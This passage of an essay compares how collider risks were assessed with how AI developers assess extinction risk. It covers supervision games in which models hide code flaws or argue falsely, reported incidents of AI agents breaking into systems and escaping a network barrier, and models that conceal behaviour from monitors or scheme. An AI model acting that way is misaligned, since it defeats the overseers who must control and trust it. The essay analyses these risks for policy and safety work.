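The other law, the Federal Tort Claims Act, lets people claim compensation for injuries the government causes. It does not let a judge stop a project in advance, and compensation would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. It also excludes claims over discretionary decisions. In 1987 a federal appeals court used that exclusion to reject claims for radiation injuries from atmospheric bomb tests, because choices about safety were part of the policy of testing. Johnson attributes the gap to the age of the two laws. Congress wrote them before the government ran large research programmes, in the same year that it created the commission that later became the Department of Energy.

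No other agency had power over RHIC either. In 1974 Congress gave a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the job of regulating commercial nuclear power, but left the government's own research laboratories to regulate themselves. A commission task force reported in 1999, the year of the strangelet scare, that outside regulation would remove "the inherent conflict of interest", but the proposal stalled. The commission's experts in reactor safety might have known no more about strangelets than the Department of Energy did, but they would have had less reason to want the experiment.

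Johnson doubts that agencies judge their own risks well, and cites the Cassini probe, which NASA launched to Saturn in 1997 with 72 pounds of plutonium on board. Its route brought it back past the Earth at 42,300 miles an hour, and if it had burned up in the atmosphere, the plutonium would have spread around the world. NASA estimated that such an accident would cause about 5,000 deaths, while critics' estimates ranged from 200,000 to 40 million.

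NASA put the chance of the Cassini accident below one in a million, and gave software errors a three-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. Cassini passed Earth safely in August 1999, but within weeks NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric. Nobody could have had good grounds for a figure of three in a trillion, though the loss doesn't prove that Cassini was dangerous. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed safety arguments applies here because the chance that NASA's analysis was wrong was far larger than the risk it reported.

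Cassini's launch did need the president's approval, unlike RHIC's start. The launch also drew a lawsuit, which failed.

### Judging a safety case without the physics

Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), considers what a judge could do if a collider case did come to trial. The judge would need expert witnesses, but anyone able to follow the calculations has spent years in particle physics. Such people usually want the experiments to go ahead, and they risk their colleagues' censure by objecting. Johnson therefore doubted whether a court should admit any testimony from particle physicists.

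He suggested that the judge look instead at how the safety case came about. A judge can use ordinary evidence to determine whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes in applying it, whether they are too ready to believe what their colleagues believe, and whether careers or money might have biased them.

RHIC does poorly on all of them. The safety case relied on models of matter that nobody had seen. Both teams misread their own results in print, the panel's chairman called the question absurd, and all four members had an interest in the collider. The LHC's record is mixed. Physicists changed their minds within two years about whether a collider could make black holes, and CERN employed most of its reviewers. But Giddings and Mangano deliberately chose unfavourable assumptions, and a second panel checked their work.

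A collider could fail all these tests and still be safe. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the tests help a judge estimate the chance that the safety argument is flawed, but not the chance of disaster if it is. Failing them could therefore justify a pause for independent review more easily than a permanent ban. By Posner's figures, RHIC's benefits exceed its operating costs by $120 million a year, so a six-month pause would have cost at most about $60 million.

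### Proposals for outside review

In *Catastrophe*, Posner suggested that Congress could require a standing federal board to review research projects in fields such as RHIC's and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Johnson prefers courts. He thinks generalist judges may have surprising advantages over agencies and should hear these cases without deferring to the agency's view of the risk from its own project. He would limit such suits to experiments in which a small trigger could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe. This excludes climate change, whose trigger is the output of whole societies over decades.

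Kent cared more about the timing of the debate and who took part in it. Once governments had agreed on limits, he wanted researchers to establish well before any experiment whether it could meet them, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He thought the answer should not depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult. He did not expect complete agreement on limits, but thought a range of carefully argued opinions would still be useful.

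Defenders of the existing system reply that only specialists can judge whether a strangelet would be positively charged or a white dwarf would stop a black hole. They are right, and a review board would have to hire some. But much of the dispute was about other questions, such as whether a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is low enough and whether a bound covers 500 million years of running. A law professor could help with those, as Johnson did when he questioned one of Kent's figures.

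They can also point out that openness worked. Outsiders and rivals found the mistakes in the RHIC papers by reading them, and no court or regulator found any. CERN answered even critics whom most physicists dismissed. Its physicist Rolf Landua met Rössler in July 2008 and then asked Nicolai to examine Rössler's argument. But publication cannot delay an experiment. Only the funders could have delayed RHIC or the LHC, and they received the corrections late or had no duty to act on them.

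An outside review is most likely to change a decision if it happens before anyone has paid for the machine. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's caveat about much stronger colliders applies to the proton collider that CERN hopes to build after the LHC. That collider is decades away, so independent reviewers would have time to find out, before governments commit the money, whether the remaining gap in the safety argument can be closed.

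## Is there anything in nature that could play the part of cosmic rays for AI?

CERN assures the public that nature has already done whatever the LHC will do "many times over". The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face warnings that their products could kill everyone, and to give the same answer they would need a comparable record from nature. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the most discussed fear, which is that an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might escape human control and destroy humanity to serve its goals, without malice.

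A natural record could put an upper limit on that risk only if it met the conditions that cosmic rays meet for colliders. It would have to contain many events at least as extreme as the new system and similar to it in the ways that matter, and we would have to be able to see any disaster among them.

### Human intelligence and human organisations

Evolution has produced one species that is far better than the rest at reasoning, planning and building. Counting extinct human relatives separately would raise the sample to a handful. People facing a superintelligence would be in the position of the other species, so humanity's survival doesn't count as a safe outcome. Nielsen writes that humans have used their superior intelligence to wipe out many species simply because it was convenient for some people.

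The collider argument depends on a record without disasters, but the record of how humans have treated other species contains many. That record is also a poor basis for predicting that AI would treat humans the same way. Natural selection shaped humans to compete for food and territory, whereas developers choose how to train a model and can test it before release. Nobody can tell from a single case how much those differences matter. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers notes that the better people treat animals, the easier it is to hope that a superhuman AI would be kind to people, though he adds that the hope may be unrealistic.

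Human organisations offer a larger sample. States, armies and companies can do things no individual can, and they sometimes pursue goals that most of their members would reject. None of the many thousands that have existed has ended humanity, but nearly all lacked the means. According to Nielsen, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity's existence, while by 1960 they plausibly could.

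The relevant record is therefore about 66 years of a few nuclear-armed states. By the rule that gives the collider bounds, 66 years without extinction rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 4.5 per cent a year. Survivors would also find no extinction in their record however high the risk had been. Nielsen adds that on at least two occasions a single person, Vasili Arkhipov in one case and Stanislav Petrov in the other, stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. The people in an organisation share the danger and can refuse to go along with it, but an AI system acting by itself would include no such person.

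### A sky without machines

If civilisations elsewhere had built AI that destroyed them and then spread from star to star, astronomers might see signs of it. They have found none. This argument resembles the supernova bound on strangelets, but that bound relied on a rough count of cosmic-ray collisions, and nobody knows how many civilisations have built advanced AI.

Suppose K civilisations have built advanced AI where astronomers could see the results, and in a fraction f of those cases the machines spread visibly. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−Kf), so seeing none rules out only values of K × f above about 3. If K is a million, f must be below about three in a million. If K is two, f could be anything up to 1, and if K is zero, there are no cases from which to estimate f.

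Even a good limit on f would not be a limit on how often AIs kill their makers. An AI that killed its makers and stayed on their planet would be invisible from Earth, while one that its makers controlled might spread across the galaxy on their behalf. Machines travelling at nearly the speed of light would also arrive soon after they became visible, as a vacuum bubble would, so few observers would have time to notice them.

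### The record of earlier models

People have used existing AI models an enormous number of times without an extinction, but those uses may not have tested the danger. Cosmic rays are reassuring because many of them collide at higher energies than the collider reaches, but a developer's newest and most capable model is more capable than any of the models people have already used.

Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarises an analysis by MIT Technology Review, says current systems are far from having the capabilities needed to cause human extinction. One contributor to that analysis saw no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone. If that is right, we would expect current systems to have a safe record whether or not later ones are dangerous. Similarly, a billion harmless collisions below the energy needed to form a dangerous particle would not show that collisions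 above it are safe.

Counting generations of models instead of uses would give only a weak limit on the risk. If 20 generations had each carried the same risk of disaster and none had caused one, we could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk above about 14 per cent per generation. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, even though developers try to make each generation more capable.

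Suppose instead that the risk is multiplied by a factor g with each generation. Let h be the expected number of disasters from the next one, which is close to the probability of disaster when both are small. Earlier generations then had h/g, h/g² and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only

h/g + h/g² + h/g³ + … = h / (g − 1).

The chance that all of them were safe is e^(−h/(g−1)). We can reject a value of h with 95 per cent confidence when h/(g−1) is at least about 3, so the record excludes only values of h above about 3 × (g − 1).

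| Growth in risk with each generation | Next-generation risk above which an endless safe record counts as strong evidence |
|---|---|
| None | any risk at all |
| 10 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Doubling | 95 per cent |

These are upper bounds on the risk, which may be zero in every row. Nobody knows g, and the risk need not grow smoothly. If it appears only above some threshold of ability, a safe record shows that no model has crossed the threshold yet, but not how far away it is.

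The systems have also changed in kind. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) is an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*. According to its published summary, the language models behind chatbots did not at first act towards goals, but reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, has led them to seek goals and even to scheme deceptively. Records of the older models are therefore a weak guide even to current ones.

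The record also includes failures. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gowers writes that he did not know about the incident's more disturbing aspects when he began his essay. AI is easier to study than strangelets in one respect, because AI systems can fail in ways that people survive and investigate, whereas no smaller runaways would warn us of a runaway strangelet.

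### Asteroids have a theory and AI does not

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how scientists use smaller events to estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroids an exception among extinction risks because the whole process is physical.

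Narayanan and Kapoor could find no suitable set of past cases for AI. They don't think the cases forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, are relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Some researchers have tried to deduce when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address control.

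A reader of their essay pointed out another difference. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so scientists can estimate the danger first and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product, so it is hard even to define what the risk would be without any safety work.

For colliders, theory filled much of the gap left by the natural record, since accepted physics put the risk at zero or close to it. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that before the first atomic bomb test, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Fermi could joke because Hans Bethe had already calculated that ignition was almost certainly impossible. Nobody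 can do an equivalent calculation for an AI system that might escape control.

Good theory can still miss dangers. Nielsen contrasts the ignition calculation with the Castle Bravo bomb, whose unexpected yield he regards as an example of dangers "latent in nature" that able scientists miss. He worries most that a superintelligence might be ten or a hundred times faster than people at finding cheap and simple ways to cause ruin. A safety argument for AI would then have to cover both what the system might do and what it might discover.

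AI has no accepted safety argument, so only the second term of the formula in *Probing the Improbable* remains, which is the risk when a safety argument can't be relied on. Physicists could judge that term tiny for colliders, but people disagree about how large it is for AI.

Some mathematicians hope to supply a theory. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman has set up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research just after he won a Fields Medal in 2026. He concedes that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried he should be.

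A theory would also need a definite hazard to work on. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) uses a standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He objects that "AI" is too vague a term to be the hazard. Physicists worried about colliders could name strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay, and calculate what each would do. Gowers describes a paper by Andrew Critch and Tsimerman that starts on the same task for AI by classifying the ways it might kill everyone, with example scenarios for each.

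### Estimates without ceilings

People have nevertheless put numbers on the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, writing that the developers were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, a figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Gowers mentions that in some circles a 30 per cent chance within five years would not count as extreme.

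Fodor (2020), in a critical essay on Ord's book *The Precipice*, reports that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI that does not share human aims accounting for about ten percentage points of that. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another.

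Max Tegmark, who with Bostrom had calculated the upper limit on the risk of accelerator disasters, gave the highest figure. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he says he has done calculations like those Arthur Compton did before the first atomic test, and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

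| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century | about 10 per cent |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3 per cent (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38 per cent (median) |
| Tegmark | 2025 | Existential threat, if someone builds highly advanced AI | 90 per cent |
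| Hubinger | 2026 | AI wipes out humanity within ten years | more than 10 per cent |

The rows describe different events over different periods, so one can't simply rank them. Hubinger's figure works out at about 1 per cent a year, which is five million times the upper bound that supernovae place on RHIC's yearly risk. But Hubinger's figure is only an estimate, and there is no such bound for AI.

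Tegmark wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". The name is a poor choice if, as Bethe suspected, Compton made his figure up. Tegmark's earlier work with Bostrom is a better model. According to Discover, they calculated the odds because physicists' reassurances about accelerators had not convinced them. They could use the Earth's late formation as evidence, but no comparable observation limits the 90 per cent figure.

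Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade others. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, without quantitative models.

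A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate very small risks without being detected. For the same reason, no record of ordinary length could confirm that a forecaster who says one in a million is right.

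They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear it are more likely to forecast its risks. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

Aryeh Englander replied in the comments on AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. They had anticipated this objection. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique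 events, but object to governments restricting people's freedom based on guesses that nobody can justify.

I find Englander's reply stronger because it uses their own premise. Their burden-of-proof argument still has force, since someone who wants to restrict others usually owes them a reason. But a developer who exposes other people to a risk owes them a reason too. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, an offer any sane passenger would refuse.

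A risk analyst commenting on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus suggested first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision, and then asking only whether it is above that level. The same approach worked for RHIC, where cheap safety research was justified across a much wider range of risk estimates than closing the collider was.

Multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake works less well when the stakes are large enough to dominate the result. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such calculations to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. De Rújula made much the same complaint when Kent multiplied the upper limit on collider risk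 derived from supernovae by the world's population.

### Does a false alarm about colliders count against AI warnings?

The LHC's black holes now appear in lists of failed prophecies, including one by Smithsonian Magazine. A few years after the LHC started, Tony Rothman, writing in Project Syndicate, used the scare as an example of damaging doomsday panics. He wasn't writing about AI, but others apply the same reasoning to it. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the columnist attributes his scepticism to the earlier warnings he has lived through, such as nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate change, though he says his view is changing.

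Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, could not find a version of this argument that worked. People once wrongly feared coffee, but this tells us little about AI. He adds that some predictions of mass death, as opposed to extinction, have come true. A list of failed extinction warnings also has an observation selection effect, because nobody would be left to write the list if a warning had come true.

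Such a list still has some value. If Thomas is right that survivors may count their own survival as evidence, a long run of false alarms is some reason to doubt the next one. How strong a reason depends on whether the next one resembles the others. Most specialists thought that colliders were safe, and the alarm came mainly from outsiders. In 2008 AP's *Scientists: Nothing to fear from atom-smasher* quoted the LHC's project leader, Lyn Evans: "Obviously, the world will not end when the LHC switches on." By contrast, some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who helped to build it.

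Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* also compares the two cases. It calls the black-hole objection "almost laughable", but claims that physicists called such a disaster only extremely unlikely, overlooking the laboratory officials who put the risk at zero. It uses the comparison to ask how large a chance of destroying humanity would outweigh an activity's benefits. That question is harder to answer for AI because no evidence sets an upper limit on the chance.

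Philip Ball thinks the warnings have received too little scrutiny because insiders make them. He argues that the AI industry encourages a belief in its special genius, which stories of a dangerously powerful product reinforce. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Business Today counters that telling people your product might cause a catastrophe is not an obvious marketing strategy. Critics of the Brookhaven panel had the opposite suspicion, that physicists with a stake in RHIC would play down its dangers.

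The wider public may also misjudge the danger. James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. In the same article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says "We are very far away" from such a disaster, and that he would worry much more about an escaped virus. Kent could test the Brookhaven panel's reassurance by redoing its calculations, but nobody can yet do that for Etzioni's reassurance or Hubinger's 10 per cent figure.

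## What can AI developers learn from how collider risks were assessed?

Nothing like advanced AI has occurred in nature, so AI developers have no equivalent of the physicists' evidence from cosmic rays. They can still learn from the procedures. Before each collider started, someone had to write a safety assessment, someone had to check it, and someone had the power to halt the project. AI companies now have to decide who will fill these roles for their own models.

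| | RHIC | LHC | OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment? | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | Five theorists, four of them based at CERN | The company's own staff |
| Who checks it? | Outside critics, after publication | A committee of outside scientists, then journal referees | Company committees and some outside evaluators |
| Did anyone set a threshold beforehand? | No | No | Yes at OpenAI, for what a model can do but not for the probability of disaster |
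| Does new evidence reopen the decision? | No, the laboratory sought no fresh approval after revising its review | CERN commissioned a new review before starting | Sometimes, since both have delayed training |
| Who can stop the work? | The Department of Energy | CERN's member states | The company |

### Who writes the assessment and who checks it

OpenAI's procedure is closer to Brookhaven's than to CERN's. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for each model, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic also tests its own models and publishes the results in system cards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company has also begun to assess the risks of training models and using them internally.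 In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and asks Congress for mandatory rules.

The four Brookhaven reviewers wanted RHIC's results for their research, while AI companies have a financial interest in their systems. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes as the biggest initial offering in history. Either interest could make people too easily satisfied that a risk is small.

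Outsiders are less able to check a safety assessment of an AI model than one of a collider. Kent found the Brookhaven panel's mistakes by reading its published review and redoing the calculations. The equivalent evidence about an AI model is mostly training records, internal tests and the model itself, all of which the company holds, so a critic who reads only what the company publishes can check its reasoning but not its data.

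Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this. They come from outside organisations but work inside the company with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "employee-like access". InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them. They would see far more than Kent did, though a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

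On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The accord is not a law, and Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it provides for no common auditor or single testing method. So each company may choose its own examiner, as Brookhaven's director did.

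Illinois has gone further. An act the governor signed on 6 July 2026 makes it the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish.

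But the auditor judges whether the developer complied with the Illinois act's requirements for its safety framework, not whether the model is safe enough. The first Brookhaven review might well have passed such an audit, because the panel did what the director had asked of it. Its mistake was to describe a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000 as comfortable. The act also gives private citizens no right to sue, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so someone in Walter Wagner's position could not bring a case under it. The attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

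### Thresholds before the work starts

Kent wanted governments to agree on limits before anyone planned a hazardous experiment. OpenAI has done better on this than either collider laboratory. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

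On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, its newest large model, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and extended its monitoring to all of the model's work with software tools. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. A rule from April 2025 already set out what the company had to do once it reached that conclusion. Nobody at Brookhaven had decided in advance what an upper limit on the risk of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 50 million, would mean for RHIC.

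A company can also change a threshold it set for itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had neared the Critical level. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since it followed a serious security failure. But the people drafting it know which model it will apply to first, and Kent wanted limits agreed early to avoid that situation.

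The framework also does not say what probability of severe harm is acceptable, only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Amodei is no more specific. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that risks can never fall "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small". CERN officials avoided that phrase because listeners might imagine a risk billions of times larger than the real one, and with AI nobody can say how large the real risk is.

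On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may surpass human abilities. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes it, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first word that actually came next, p₂ to the second and so on for N words, its perplexity is

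(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

The comparison with cosmic rays worked only because anyone could calculate the centre-of-mass energy of a collision and get the same answer. Perplexity does not meet that standard for AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI publishes because they come from its own internal code. He also accepts that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, so a model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

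Governments could instead use Kent's method to limit the probability of catastrophe. Keeping expected deaths below one a year in a population of eight billion would require a yearly risk below about 10^-10. Hubinger's estimate, spread over ten years, is about 80 million times higher than that limit. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about 400,000 times higher. Under either estimate, the limit would forbid AI development altogether, and it wouldn't help anyone tell careful plans from reckless ones.

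The more basic objection to a numerical limit is that nobody could show whether an AI system met it. Engineers can calculate the dose that people near a waste site will receive, but no one has an equivalent method for AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of extinction risk are guesses, a limit would only encourage companies to guess low.

Amodei (2026) objects to a single number for another reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. Colliders are different, because whether strange matter is stable is a fact of nature that no amount of care at Brookhaven could change. But a regulator could still apply a threshold to a particular AI plan together with its safeguards.

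### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT, sketches a method for calculating his Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. The method assumes that people will supervise a very capable AI with the help of weaker systems they already trust, and treats this supervision as a contest between a guard and a stronger opponent.

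1. AI models of different abilities play games that stand in for supervision. In one, a model argues for a false answer in a debate. In another, it hides a flaw in computer code that its opponent must find.
2. The researchers fit a curve relating skill at each game to general ability. They measure both with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in eleven.
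3. From the curves they calculate how often the guard would win. They also consider a chain, in which each model that has passed supervision becomes a guard for the next.
4. The chance that the guard fails is the estimate of losing control.

For a gap of 400 points, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three. It succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Tegmark's public figure of 90 per cent is close to the failure rate in those three games. The paper claims only that the method would estimate the Compton constant once researchers applied it in more realistic settings.

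The constant describes a single attempt at supervision. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of keeping control through n attempts is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of keeping control through 100 attempts is 37 per cent. The paper therefore argues that people also need to know how often the risk recurs, and that good policy could make it recur less often.

The results are not a forecast, because the games are simple, the size of the gap is a guess, and the method assumes that the stronger system is working against its guard. If it isn't, a weak guard may do no harm. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the worst about black holes, but they still found white dwarfs that would not have survived if the black holes were dangerous, which made their reassuring conclusion stronger. Worst-case assumptions don't strengthen an alarming result in this way. The real risk could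 also be higher than the results suggest, because real supervision could be harder than the games.

The formula in *Probing the Improbable* shows how much the total risk depends on whether the model is sound. If a method puts the risk at 90 per cent and has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the total risk is between 81 and 91 per cent. If the method has a 90 per cent chance of being irrelevant to real systems, the total is between 9 and 99 per cent. The second case seems closer to the truth for a model built on four games. It may still be worth requiring developers to publish such a calculation, because it would give critics something definite to correct, as Brookhaven's did.

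### How much confidence an AI safety case deserves

Other hazardous industries ask for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended that companies produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

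*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite being able to, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable, much as the Earth's survival becomes weaker evidence of safety with each more powerful collider. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet shown that the argument from controls can support a full safety case.

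Suppose a developer did produce one. With invented numbers, let the case conclude that a training run has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let the argument rest on ten separate claims, each 99 per cent certain, and let a false claim lead to catastrophe one time in 1,000. The chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, so

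P(catastrophe) ≈ 10^-6 + 0.1 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-4.

That is 100 times the reported risk and equal to the ceiling in the first Brookhaven review. The developer would have to be 99.99 per cent certain of every claim to bring the total risk down to about two in a million.

It is hard to see how AI developers could reach such certainty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied an established method, Assurance 2.0, to an argument that a model was unable to help with serious cyberattacks. The researchers struggled to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the argument by showing which doubts mattered most. They also proposed using a panel of language models to make the estimates easier to reproduce, though agreement among the models would not make the estimates more reliable if they all overlooked the same problem.

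AI developers have evidence that the physicists lacked, because AI systems have already broken out of their test environments, whereas no collider has ever made a strangelet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a model that OpenAI was training got past a network barrier and gained limited access to the internet. A safety case written before either event would probably have claimed that the barriers would hold. Anyone who put the chance that this claim was wrong at 1 per cent would have been far too confident.

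The incidents provide much less evidence about what happens after a claim fails. Both ended without a catastrophe, but two such cases rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance of catastrophe above 78 per cent per failure. The other evidence that the chance is far lower is that today's models probably lack the abilities a catastrophe would need, which is the argument from inability again.

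OpenAI's answer is to use several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes isolating models during training, monitoring what they do and training them to behave as intended. If three layers each failed independently one time in 20, all three would fail together one time in 8,000. But the failures might not be independent, because a model that had learned to conceal what it was doing could both pass its behaviour tests and mislead the monitors. The collider physicists never had to consider whether a strangelet would behave differently when it was being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to halt work if such recognition exceeds a set level.

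Dependence between the arguments strengthened the case that black holes at the LHC would be safe, but for AI the most worrying failure is one that weakens several protections at once.

### Reopening the decision

As of 2016, Brookhaven had made no new safety assessment of RHIC. AI companies have been more willing to revisit their decisions. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After an incident in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei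 said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

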